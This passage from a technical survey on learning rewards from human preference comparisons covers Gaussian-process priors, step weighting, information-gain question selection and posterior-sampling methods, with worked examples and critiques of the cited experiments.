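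Fitting the regret model properly is harder. $V^*$ is the maximum of $\mathbf{d}_\pi^{\top}\mathbf{r}$ over all policies, where $\mathbf{d}_\pi$ now counts expected visits from a given state onward. The gap in regret between two clips is therefore no longer linear in the rewards, and the Gaussian formulas don't apply. Knox and colleagues approximate the maximum with a fixed set of policies whose expected visits they estimate in advance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that regret fits human preferences better, but that summed reward is still attractive because it is simpler to learn with.

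### When some moments count more

People might also give some steps more weight than others when they compare trajectories, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) cite psychological research on selective attention. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the idea that judgments often depend on a few decisive moments. Neither team measured which moments influenced its annotators.

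Verma and Metcalf's method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a network to predict the next state from the steps so far. The network's attention weights $\alpha_t$ indicate how much it relied on each step. The method multiplies these weights by the run's predicted return $\hat G$ to get a target $\alpha_t\hat G$ for each step reward. It then adds a term to the usual logistic loss that penalizes the squared distance between the step rewards and these targets. The probability of an answer still depends on an unweighted sum, so the method adds a prior about where the reward lies but leaves the model of how people judge unchanged.

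A Gaussian process could express a similar belief by giving important steps a larger prior variance. If the rewards are independent under the prior, each posterior mean is the prior variance times a weighted total of that step's visit counts, so a larger variance means a larger share of the credit. This version would also avoid a flaw in the attention-based targets, which all have the same sign as the run's predicted return because attention weights are never negative. If the hurried run has a predicted return of 3, the spill gets a positive target, and a large one if the network relied on it heavily, so the preference loss has to counteract it. A larger prior variance lets the spill's reward move in either direction.

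On simulated robot-arm tasks, Hindsight PRIOR reached an average normalised success rate of 0.66, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, the method it extends. On locomotion tasks, its normalised return was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for PEBBLE. In a window-opening task, it did better with 20% wrong labels than PEBBLE did with perfect ones. Spreading the predicted return evenly over the steps gave roughly PEBBLE's performance, so the uneven weights matter. However, the labels came from a program that always picked the higher total reward, apart from deliberate mistakes in the window test. The results therefore show that uneven credit helps recover a sum from few labels, but they don't show how people judge.

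Gao and colleagues change the sum itself. Their method, search-based preference weighting, needs at least one expert demonstration. For each step of a run, it finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. The run's score is then

$$\sum_t w_t\, r(x_t), \qquad w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{-d_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour expert-like steps. The score is still linear in the step rewards, so the same weights would work in a Gaussian process. One only has to replace each visit count by the total weight of those visits. Suppose the expert only takes A steps, and B is at a distance of 1 from A. With $\tau=0.7$, the best of the five values Gao and colleagues tried, the three steps of ABB have weights of 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, and its counts change from (1, 2) to (0.68, 0.32).

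Because the weights add up to 1, the score is an average and doesn't depend on the length of a run. Forty ordinary steps score the same as twenty, so comparing such runs can't reveal a penalty for taking longer. This doesn't matter when all clips have the same length.

The table gives success rates on three simulated robot-arm tasks with 200 labels. The middle column uses the same weights as the last column, but treats them as targets in the style of Hindsight PRIOR.

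| Task | Unweighted sum | Weights as targets | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 23% | 37% | 75% |
| Handle-pull | 27% | 33% | 59% |
| Dial-turn | 44% | 38% | 48% |

The weighted method improved less on the unweighted sum where that sum already worked well. On lever-pull, success rose only from 95% to 98%. The weighted method also had a demonstration that the unweighted one lacked. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because other ways of combining the demonstration with the labels mostly did worse, and imitating the demonstration alone succeeded only 17% of the time on sweep.

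The logistic loss keeps separating two runs after the preferred one scores higher, because each label's gradient is weighted by the probability of the opposite label, which is still 0.27 when the preferred run scores 1 higher. Gao and colleagues overstate the problem when they explain the failure of the unweighted sum by saying that this separation stops. A more likely cause is that many reward functions, including nearly flat ones, fit 200 labels equally well.

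They also collected 200 labels from experienced annotators on each of two tasks. Search-based weighting succeeded 56% and 70% of the time, while Preference Transformer, which learns its weights from the labels alone, succeeded 19% and 39% of the time. Gao and colleagues suggest that a few key states drive people's preferences. But no method in this test fitted an unweighted sum to the human labels alone, so the advantage could come from the demonstration.

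### Labels from people who want different things

Designers often pool several people's labels and fit a single reward function. If the link is linear and has the same slope for everyone, this recovers the average of their reward functions, because the average label is proportional to the average gap in return. Pooling generally doesn't recover that average if the link is logistic.

Suppose 60% of people think run X is better than run Y by 2, and 40% think Y is better by 10. On average, Y is better by 2.8. With a temperature of 1, the first group chooses X 88% of the time and the second group almost never does, so X wins 53% of all comparisons and the model infers that X is better by 0.11. The minority's strong preference has hardly more effect than a mild one would, because they can't choose Y more than 100% of the time. The model also measures each person's gaps in units of that person's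 noise, so it gives less weight to people who answer carelessly.

Pooled answers can also be inconsistent with every possible reward function. Suppose three equally large groups rank three runs in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two-thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. The best fit is a three-way tie, which predicts 50% for each of these comparisons when the actual figure is 67%. Further labels only concentrate the posterior on the tie. Dropping additivity doesn't help, because preferences based on a single value for each run can't form a cycle.

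The usual remedy is to model people separately while sharing some information between them. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes methods that infer a hidden variable for each person, sort people into groups or build each person's reward from common components. The self-driving planner also takes this approach, using one Gaussian process for drivers in general and another for how the passenger deviates from them.

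However, separate reward models don't guarantee that everyone gets a good policy. Kim and Choi simulated 12 users who wanted a running robot to move at different speeds, and fitted a reward model to each. When they trained each user's policy from the same starting point, the average satisfaction score was 0.34. Starting from policies already trained for other users raised it to 0.51, because some reward models are hard to optimise from scratch.

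### A Gaussian process on the whole run

The whole-trajectory approach drops the sum and models a person's judgment of the complete run directly. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, extend the 2020 method that placed a Gaussian process on trajectory features. They write

$$R(\tau)=f(\Psi(\tau)),$$

where $\Psi(\tau)$ is a short list of features of the run and $f$ is an unknown function with a Gaussian process prior. Their kernel is

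$$k(\Psi,\Psi') = e^{-\theta\lVert\Psi-\Psi'\rVert^2} - e^{-\theta\lVert\Psi-\bar\Psi\rVert^2-\theta\lVert\Psi'-\bar\Psi\rVert^2}.$$

The first term is a squared exponential with a signal variance of 1. The second term fixes $f$ at zero for an arbitrary reference point $\bar\Psi$, since comparisons can't determine the level of $f$.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that the reference point adds no assumption, because shifting any function so that it is zero at $\bar\Psi$ leaves all preferences unchanged. This is true of individual functions, but the kernel changes their prior probabilities. The difference in value between two runs that are far from each other and from $\bar\Psi$ has a prior variance of 2. If one of them lies at $\bar\Psi$, the variance is only 1, so differences from the reference run tend to be smaller under the prior. Subtracting $f(\bar\Psi)$ from an ordinary Gaussian process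 $f$ would also make the function zero at $\bar\Psi$, but without this side effect. The resulting kernel is $k_0(\Psi,\Psi')-k_0(\Psi,\bar\Psi)-k_0(\bar\Psi,\Psi')+1$, where $k_0$ is the squared exponential.

The inference is the same as for single items, with a probit link and the Laplace approximation.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the method in three simulations:

- **Driver**: a car in traffic, with four features: speed, heading, distance to another car and distance to the nearest lane centre.
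- **Tosser**: a robot that hits a falling capsule towards baskets, with two features: the capsule's maximum range and its number of flips.
- **Swimmer**: a three-link swimming robot, with ten features that are simply the averages of its states and actions over time.

The experiments compared the Gaussian process with a model whose reward is linear in the same features. Each method chose up to 200 questions by expected information gain, and a simulated person answered them according to a hidden reward. When the hidden reward was a quadratic polynomial, the Gaussian process predicted new answers better in all three tasks, and the linear model's accuracy varied widely between runs. When the hidden reward was linear, the linear model learned faster. The Gaussian process caught up in Driver and Tosser but was still behind in Swimmer after 200 questions, because a flexible function of ten features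 takes more answers to fit.

In all these simulations, the hidden reward depended only on the features the model received, and the answers followed the probit link that the model assumes. The results therefore show that a flexible function helps when the features are right, but not what happens when an important feature is missing.

### Ten people and a golfing robot

In the user study by Bıyık and colleagues, a real robot arm played a form of mini-golf. Ten people each gave scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets. The robot was not told the scores or the targets' locations, and its only features were the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus 5 random test questions, then rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9.

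| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. The linear model was bound to get a low rating on this task, because a reward linear in speed and angle always has its maximum at the edge of the robot's range, so the model could never select a target in the middle. The accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers in total.

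A golf shot with two settings is also much more like a single item than a long sequence of actions. The study shows that real people's comparisons can train such a model with 15 questions, but it doesn't test whether a few features can summarise a long, complicated sequence.

### What each prior can express

Suppose a person wants a cup and a spoon together, and neither is useful alone. The table shows the true values of four possible runs and the closest additive fit, measured relative to fetching nothing.

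| Robot fetches | True value | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cup only | 0 | 5 |
| Spoon only | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If the spoon is out of reach, a robot with the additive model will spend effort fetching a useless cup. A Gaussian process on two features, one for the cup and one for the spoon, can fit all four values. An additive model can also fit them if the designer anticipates the interaction and has the state record what the robot has already fetched. The first item then earns nothing and the second earns 10.

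Mathematically, the two priors differ only in the covariance they give to pairs of runs. A prior on steps gives $\mathbf{z}^{\top}K\mathbf{z}'$, which is linear in each run's visit counts. A squared exponential covariance on features isn't linear, so it allows interactions and diminishing returns. It can also account for the order of steps if one of the features encodes it.

The drawback is that $f$ assigns no value to individual steps. Standard dynamic programming works backwards from the end of a task, which requires that the value of the remaining steps doesn't depend on what came before. A feature such as average speed breaks this requirement. If the person likes an average of 1 metre per second, the right speed for the last ten steps depends on the speed so far. Averaging over a policy's runs can also mislead. A policy that produces runs at 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second equally often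 has the ideal average, but the person likes neither run. Evaluating a policy with $f$ therefore requires the whole distribution of runs, whereas expected visitation frequencies are enough with a prior on steps.

Bıyık and colleagues largely avoid this problem by choosing from 1,000 trajectories computed in advance. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, the 2020 version, also assumes a deterministic environment, so the robot can reproduce any trajectory it selects. In a random environment, one could give $f(\Psi(\tau))$ to a reinforcement learning algorithm as a reward at the end of each run. But the algorithm would then have to work out which steps contributed to that reward, so credit assignment would again be a problem during planning.

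One could also add the two kernels, which models the worth of a run as $\mathbf{z}^{\top}\mathbf{r}+g(\Psi(\tau))$, where $g$ has its own Gaussian process prior. A planner could then use $\mathbf{r}$ and ignore $g$. This is safe only if $g$ is small, and the data don't always determine how to divide a preference between the two parts. For example, someone who prefers fast runs might value each fast step or a high average speed. If all runs have the same length, both explanations can fit equally well, and the split then depends on the prior variances.

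Even when credit isn't assigned to individual steps, it must still be assigned to features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison pairs a large red box with a small blue one, the labels fit a preference for red as well as for size. A Gaussian process that treats size and colour symmetrically would give a large blue box and a small red one equal mean rewards and remain uncertain about both. A neural network might confidently attribute the preference to colour.

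Hwang and colleagues ask people to give a short reason for their preference, for example that the robot picked up the large box, and train the reward model to explain the preference using features related to that reason. This made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate when the correlations in its training data no longer held, and policies performed up to twice as well on new tasks.

### Gaits and language-model answers

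A whole-trajectory model suits tasks in which people judge only the complete result. One example is tuning the gait of an exoskeleton, a wearable robot that moves its user's legs. Bıyık and colleagues report that Tucker and colleagues (2020) used comparisons to search for the gait a user finds most comfortable. The aim is only to find the best gait, so it doesn't matter which moment of a step felt wrong or how two uncomfortable gaits compare.

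Reward models for language models similarly score a complete answer without dividing the score among its words. Knox and colleagues describe such an answer as a trajectory with a single step, so the sum of rewards has only one term.

The Bayesian versions are closely related to the Gaussian process. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating the uncertainty of these models, including a *Bayesian linear head*. This head takes a language model's vector representation $\mathbf{e}$ of an answer and scores the answer as $\boldsymbol\theta^{\top}\mathbf{e}$, with a Gaussian prior on $\boldsymbol\theta$. This makes it a Gaussian process on whole answers, with a kernel proportional to $\mathbf{e}^{\top}\mathbf{e}'$. The logistic link and the Laplace approximation are the same as for trajectories.

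To save computation, *RewardUQ* leaves out the weight that the Laplace approximation gives each comparison. As in label regression, the uncertainty then doesn't depend on how people answered. With a logistic link these weights are never above 1/4, so without them every comparison counts at least four times as much as it should. Rescaling the uncertainty by a single factor can correct its overall level, but it can't restore the difference in weight between close and lopsided comparisons.

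The tests used three training sets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and measured accuracy and whether confidence was justified on the RewardBench benchmark. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but an ensemble of small neural networks beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback data. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method. The linear head did much better with a language model already trained as a reward model, because it can only use distinctions present in $\mathbf{e}$. The other methods tested were a second kind of ensemble and a dropout method, so the results don't show whether a nonlinear kernel would improve on the linear one.

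Two other recent methods also keep the Bayesian part small. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model and uses the uncertainty to choose questions. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior over the reward from a few examples supplied when the model is in use, so a user can change what the model rewards without retraining it.

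## Choosing comparisons by the information they give

Each answer supplies at most one bit, so the choice of which two runs to show matters. The person's answer is close to random if the runs are nearly identical, and obvious in advance if one is a perfect delivery and the other ends with the cup on the floor. In both cases, the person watches two complete runs and the posterior hardly changes. With only a few dozen answers to collect, few can be wasted. A Gaussian process can help avoid such comparisons because it gives the uncertainty about every pair before anyone answers.

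### Expected information gain

The *expected information gain* of a pair is the amount by which its answer should reduce uncertainty about the rewards, averaged over the possible answers. It equals

$$I(\mathbf{r};y) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{r}}\big[H(y\mid\mathbf{r})\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits. An answer with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ has entropy $h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 when $p$ is one half and 0 when the answer is certain.

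The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is under the current posterior. The second measures how unpredictable the answer would still be if the rewards were known, averaged over the posterior. This remaining unpredictability comes from the person's own inconsistency. The gain also equals the expected drop in the entropy of the rewards, but the form above is much easier to use because an answer has only two values, while the reward vector may have 300 entries.

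The table applies the formula to four simple beliefs about the gap in return between two runs, with a logistic link and a temperature of 1.

| Belief about the gap | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if the rewards were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 or −1, equally likely | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 5 or −5, equally likely | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

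If questions were chosen by how unpredictable their answers are, all the rows except "exactly 5" would score equally. Information gain is highest for the last row, where the model can't predict the answer but the person could easily give it. Bıyık and colleagues point out that choosing questions by information gain therefore also favours those that are easy for people.

### The calculation with a Gaussian process

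With a probit link and the Laplace approximation, the posterior over the difference in total reward between two runs is Gaussian, with mean $m$ and variance $V$. If the Gaussian process is defined over whole runs, $V$ is the sum of the two runs' variances minus twice their covariance. If it is defined over steps, $m=\mathbf{x}^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and $V=\mathbf{x}^{\top}\Sigma\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the difference in visit counts, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ the estimated rewards and $\Sigma$ their posterior covariance.

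Let $c$ be the standard deviation of the noise in the perceived gap. Averaging the probit link over a Gaussian gives another probit curve, so the predicted probability of preferring the first run is $\Phi(m/\sqrt{c^2+V})$. The entropy of this probability is the first term of the gain.

The second term requires the average of $h(\Phi(\Delta/c))$ over all plausible gaps $\Delta$, which has no closed form. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* replaces this entropy curve with a bell curve of nearly the same shape, $\exp(-\Delta^2/(c^2\pi\ln 2))$, whose average over a Gaussian is easy to calculate. The result is

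$$I \approx h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{c^2+V}}\right)\right) - \sqrt{\frac{a}{a+V}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(a+V)}\right), \qquad a=\frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}\,c^2\approx 1.09\,c^2.$$

(The published formula uses half this value of $a$ in the second term. With that value, a pair whose gap is certain can still appear informative: a known gap of $0.71c$ would seem to give 0.16 bits, when its answer can't teach anything.)

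In this example, $c=1$ and the rewards for A and B have independent priors with unit variance. The table gives the information from comparing the run AAA with three others, both before any answers and much later, when the posterior for $r_A-r_B$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.22.

| AAA compared with | Bits at the start | Bits later |
|---|---|---|
| AAB | 0.41 | 0.016 |
| ABB | 0.65 | 0.021 |
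| BBB | 0.76 | 0.012 |

At the start, BBB is the best run to compare with AAA, because the gap of three steps is large relative to the person's noise and the answer almost settles which kind of step is better. Later, the person would nearly always prefer AAA to BBB, so that comparison becomes the least useful and ABB becomes the best choice. The same criterion therefore first picks comparisons that reveal the order of the runs, then closer pairs, which are better for measuring the size of the gaps.

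Comparing a run with itself has $m=V=0$ and a gain of zero, so the criterion never ranks it above another pair. An earlier criterion, *volume removal*, can select such pairs. Lindner and colleagues tried it and found that it often got stuck.

Bıyık and colleagues search a fixed pool of trajectories for the pair with the highest gain. A pool of 1,000 runs contains 499,500 pairs, but calculating the gain for each pair requires only $m$, $V$ and the formula. In their three simulated tasks, a Gaussian process learned a quadratic reward clearly faster with questions chosen this way than with random ones. The golf study showed the same advantage with real people's answers.

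In simulation, chosen questions help most with unusual behaviour, so the size of their advantage depends on the test runs. Random action sequences mostly produce dull runs in which the car barely moves or the robot misses the capsule. Bıyık and colleagues therefore selected a diverse set of test runs. They note that with too many test runs, random questions can look as good as chosen ones or better, because dull runs then dominate both the training questions and the test.

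### When only the best run matters

Learning the whole reward function requires asking people about bad runs too. Comparing two painful exoskeleton gaits can give a high information gain, although only the best gait matters to the wearer.

Bıyık and colleagues explain why an obvious remedy, choosing the question that gives the most information about which run is best, is impractical. For each run that might be the best, one would have to draw many reward functions from the posterior, keep only those under which that run has the highest reward, and use them to predict the answer to every candidate question.

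Their simpler remedy is to include the run with the highest estimated reward in every pair and choose the other run by information gain. The search avoids runs that are clearly worse, because the answer would be predictable and the gain low. It has to consider only 999 pairs in a pool of 1,000 runs.

The tests used hidden rewards drawn from the Gaussian process prior, with 50 repetitions per task and up to 200 questions. The restricted search came closest to the best run when there were few answers. The unrestricted search was much slower to compute and did better, if at all, only after many questions.

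### Information about the difference between policies

An agent usually has to choose a policy rather than a single run. Lindner and colleagues developed *Information Directed Reward Learning* for this case. The method uses the environment's dynamics to identify which rewards could affect the choice of policy, and queries only those.

They first consider maximising information about the identity of the best policy, and reject it for two reasons. It requires a probability distribution over all policies, which is intractable. It also spends questions on separating policies with almost the same return, although choosing the wrong one would cost very little. Their algorithm instead repeats four steps:

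1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find a nearly optimal policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in expected return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.
4. Update the posterior with the answer.

When the questions run out, the agent optimises a policy for the posterior mean of the rewards.

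A Gaussian process makes both choices simple. The difference in expected return between two policies has variance $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is again the difference in their expected visitation frequencies. The entropy of a Gaussian rises with its variance, so step 2 picks the pair of policies for which this variance is largest.

For step 3, suppose a question measures a weighted sum of rewards $\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$ with noise variance $s^2$. After the answer, the variance of the difference becomes

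$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\mathbf{v} - \frac{(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\mathbf{x})^2}{\mathbf{x}^{\top}\Sigma\mathbf{x}+s^2}.$$

The best question maximizes the fraction. The numerator is large when the answer is strongly correlated with the difference between the two policies. As with measured returns, the algorithm can score every question before asking it. Information gain about the whole reward function depends only on $\mathbf{x}^{\top}\Sigma\mathbf{x}$, the uncertainty of the answer, so it doesn't account for how the agent will use the reward.

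The food-collecting robot has two plausible routes, which differ only in whether they collect the apple or the corn. It can ask the person to rate any of the four foods. Suppose all rewards are independent with variance 1, and $s^2=0.1$. The difference in reward between the routes has a variance of 2. Rating the cherry or the pear doesn't change this variance. Rating the apple lowers it to 1.09, and rating the corn as well lowers it to 0.18. So the robot needs two ratings, whereas a method designed to learn all the rewards equally well would use four.

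If the person reported how much better the apple is than the corn, with the same noise, one answer would lower the variance to 0.10. A one-bit answer doesn't give the size of the difference, but the robot only needs to know which is better.

The exact formulas require answers that are linear in the rewards, with Gaussian noise, so Lindner and colleagues handle comparisons with the linear approximation that label regression uses.

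### How well directed questions work

Lindner and colleagues compared their method with choosing questions at random, by information gain about the reward, and by several other rules. In all the experiments, a program answered the questions according to a hidden reward function. In 10-by-10 grid worlds where the agent had to find the most valuable object, their method found better policies with few questions, whether it asked for ratings of states or comparisons of two states.

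The driving simulation tested comparisons of trajectories. The researchers drew 200 reward functions from the prior, computed a policy for each, and let the algorithm choose among all pairs of these policies. The directed method again did best, but only slightly better than choosing pairs by information gain about the reward. In such a simple environment, learning the reward well and learning the best policy require much the same comparisons.

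The lead was much larger in a corridor task, where a simulated robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the researchers measured how much less return the resulting policy earned than one trained on the true reward.

| Rule for choosing questions | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 15 ± 1 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.5 |
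| Directed, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |
| Directed, candidates updated once | 7.6 ± 0.8 | 12 ± 1 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did slightly worse here than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. With the directed method, the first questions were about the starting area, and later ones were about areas further along as the policy learned to reach them. The resulting estimate of the reward function was accurate where the policy needed it, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

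However, the questions in the corridor were ratings of short clips, so the largest gains come from numerical feedback, for which the Gaussian formulas are exact, not from comparisons. The method is also slow. Updating the candidate policies after every question took about 40 hours, compared with two to three hours for the other rules.

For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues trained a neural network on comparisons of clips and used the Laplace approximation to form a Gaussian belief over the weights of its last layer, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. They tested it with 1,400 comparisons on each of eight standard control tasks. On average, it learned good policies faster than choosing questions at random or by information gain about the reward. It was clearly better on Hopper, similar on Walker2d and worse than random questions on HalfCheetah. Part of this variation probably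 came from its pool of questions, which included clips from the candidate policies. The other methods didn't have these clips.

Lindner and colleagues also warn that rewards learned this way may transfer badly to other environments. If the pear is within reach in another kitchen, the robot still has only its prior belief about it.

### Replacing the Gaussian process in a neural reward model

Information gain needs only a set of plausible reward functions, and these need not come from a Gaussian process. If $M$ sampled reward models predict that the person will prefer the first run with probabilities $p_1,\ldots,p_M$, then

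$$I \approx h\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\right)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}h(p_j).$$

Getting the samples without much computation is difficult. The usual approach is to train an ensemble of several networks from different random starting points and retrain all of them as answers arrive.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (September 2026) introduces a faster method, PreferenceEKF. It first trains a reward network briefly on eight labelled pairs, recording how the weights change. From these changes it extracts 200 directions in which the weights can vary, and it puts a Gaussian belief on the position along these directions. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief. The filter approximates the link function with a straight line around the current estimate, then conditions the Gaussian on the new label without retraining on the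 old ones.

This approach is similar to the methods described so far. Step rewards still add up to returns, the link is still logistic, and for small changes in the weights the step rewards are still jointly Gaussian. But the covariance now comes from the network's gradients rather than a kernel that a designer chose. The belief also includes no uncertainty about changes outside the 200 directions, much as the simplest inducing-point approximation leaves out uncertainty far from its chosen points.

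Like label regression, the filter uses the same noise variance for every label, here 0.07. But when two runs seem equally good, a 0-or-1 label has a variance of 0.25, so the filter treats the label as about 3.6 times as informative as it is. Even so, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods tested on one of the locomotion tasks.

The main experiments covered 12 tasks in locomotion, pen twirling and maze navigation. Each method started with the eight initial labels and then queried 60 pairs from a pool of 150,000 pairs of 50-step clips. A program gave the labels, and roughly 5 to 15% were wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted new labels better than an ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation of the whole network, and about as well as a sampling method for the last layer. It ran about five times as fast as the ensemble and took 12 minutes, compared with 13 hours for the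 sampling method.

Choosing questions by information gain contributed little to this result. The table shows how much it improved each method's score over choosing questions at random. The score averages prediction quality over the whole learning process.

| Method | Improvement over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
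| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained most from chosen questions but still did worse than PreferenceEKF, so better inference can matter more than better questions. For PreferenceEKF, two simpler rules, asking where the sampled models disagree most or where the answer is least predictable, did no better than random questions. With crowdsourced human labels, no method did better with chosen questions than with random ones. The paper suggests that the annotators wanted different things, which a belief with a single peak can't represent. The policies trained on the learned rewards also performed about equally well across methods.

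### Planning runs that are worth comparing

All these methods choose pairs from runs that already exist or that current policies produce. If none of those runs shows the robot lifting the cup, no choice of pairs can reveal how much the person values lifting it. *UBP2* (June 2026), short for uncertainty-balanced preference planning, therefore uses uncertainty earlier, when deciding what the robot should do next.

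It trains ensembles of networks for the reward, the environment's dynamics and the long-run value. Before each action, the planner imagines many short sequences of steps and gives each imagined step the score

$$\mu_r(s,a)+\lambda_r\sigma_r(s,a)+\lambda_d\sigma_d(s,a),$$

where $\mu_r$ is the ensemble's average reward, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_d$ measure the uncertainty about the reward and the dynamics. A similar bonus applies to the estimated value at the end of the sequence. The robot takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. A high score can mean that a step is probably good or that the model is very unsure about it, so the robot tries both kinds.

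*UBP2* chooses pairs of clips for labelling by the mean plus the standard deviation of its reward networks' predictions, rather than by information gain. Each network predicts the probability that the first clip wins. Suppose two networks predict 0.2 and 0.8 for one pair, and both predict 0.95 for another. The first pair scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the second scores 0.95, so the second ranks higher even though it has no information gain and the first has 0.28 bits.

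The rule nevertheless beat choosing pairs by disagreement or by the entropy of the predicted answer on the difficult tasks where the researchers compared the three. The reason isn't clear from these tests, which did not include information gain itself.

The main experiments used ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with budgets from 500 labels for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering a nail. The labels came from the true reward. Averaged over training and all tasks, *UBP2* succeeded 76.1% of the time. The same planner without uncertainty bonuses or *UBP2*'s method of choosing pairs reached 62.6%, and two methods without planning reached 61.6% and 60.8%. The gain was largest on drawer opening, where *UBP2* reached 77.7% and the best alternative reached 43.7%. On pressing a coffee button, both methods without planning did slightly better than *UBP2*.

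Removing one component at a time shows where the improvement came from.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertain rewards | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertain values | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertain dynamics | 69.8% |
| No special choice of pairs | 69.3% |

The bonus for uncertain rewards, the part closest to the Gaussian process methods, made almost no difference. Exploring unfamiliar dynamics and choosing which pairs to compare mattered much more, though the choice of pairs still used the spread of the reward networks' predictions.

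*UBP2* uses Gaussian processes only in its theory. Its guarantees assume Gaussian process models of the reward and the dynamics whose error bars reliably contain the true values, and the paper acknowledges that ensembles may not have this property. The ensembles' spread may also be a poor measure of risk, since success at opening the drawer fell from 77.7% to 30.8% when the planner penalised uncertainty during evaluation instead of rewarding it.

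## Posterior sampling with pairs of trajectories

Novoseller and colleagues designed Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) for tasks in which running the agent is as burdensome as asking a person for a label. For example, every bad run matters when a patient is wearing a robot, whereas a simulated robot can make thousands of bad runs without consequence. They measure DPS's success by regret, counting the return lost in both runs of every pair. Showing a person two bad runs therefore increases regret, even if the person's answer is informative.

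### The loop

DPS keeps one posterior over the step rewards and another over the transition probabilities, which the agent also has to learn. It repeats five steps:

1. Draw a complete set of transition probabilities and a complete reward function from the posteriors.
2. Compute the best policy for this draw by value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming.
3. Make a second, independent draw and compute its best policy too.
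4. Run each policy once and ask the person which run was better.
5. Update the transition posterior with every transition in both runs, and the reward posterior with the label.

The reward posterior can come from any suitable model. Novoseller and colleagues tried three: linear regression on differences, Gaussian process regression with one label per run, and a Gaussian process preference model with a logistic link.

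The loop combines two earlier ideas. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) describes an agent that draws one sample from its posterior per episode and observes its rewards directly. The self-sparring algorithms of Sui and colleagues use one posterior to draw both options in each comparison, but they address bandit problems, which have no transitions to learn.

### Learning the transition probabilities

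For each state-action pair, DPS uses a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard prior over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter $\alpha_0$ acts like a number of imaginary earlier visits to each possible next state. Suppose the agent has tried the pair $n$ times and reached state $j$ on $n_j$ of them. With $S$ states in total, the expected probability of reaching $j$ next time is

$$\frac{\alpha_0+n_j}{S\alpha_0+n}.$$

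The posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, so updating it only requires counting.

The choice of $\alpha_0$ matters when there are many states, as in Mountain Car, which has 100. After seeing an action lead to some state once, an agent gives that outcome a probability of only 2% next time if $\alpha_0=1$, but 95% if $\alpha_0=0.0005$, the best value Novoseller and colleagues found. Using such a small value amounts to assuming that each action leads to only a few different states.

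Two runs of 50 steps provide 100 observed transitions but at most one bit of information about the rewards. Novoseller and colleagues therefore expect the agent to learn the dynamics much faster than the rewards.

### Why the agent draws twice

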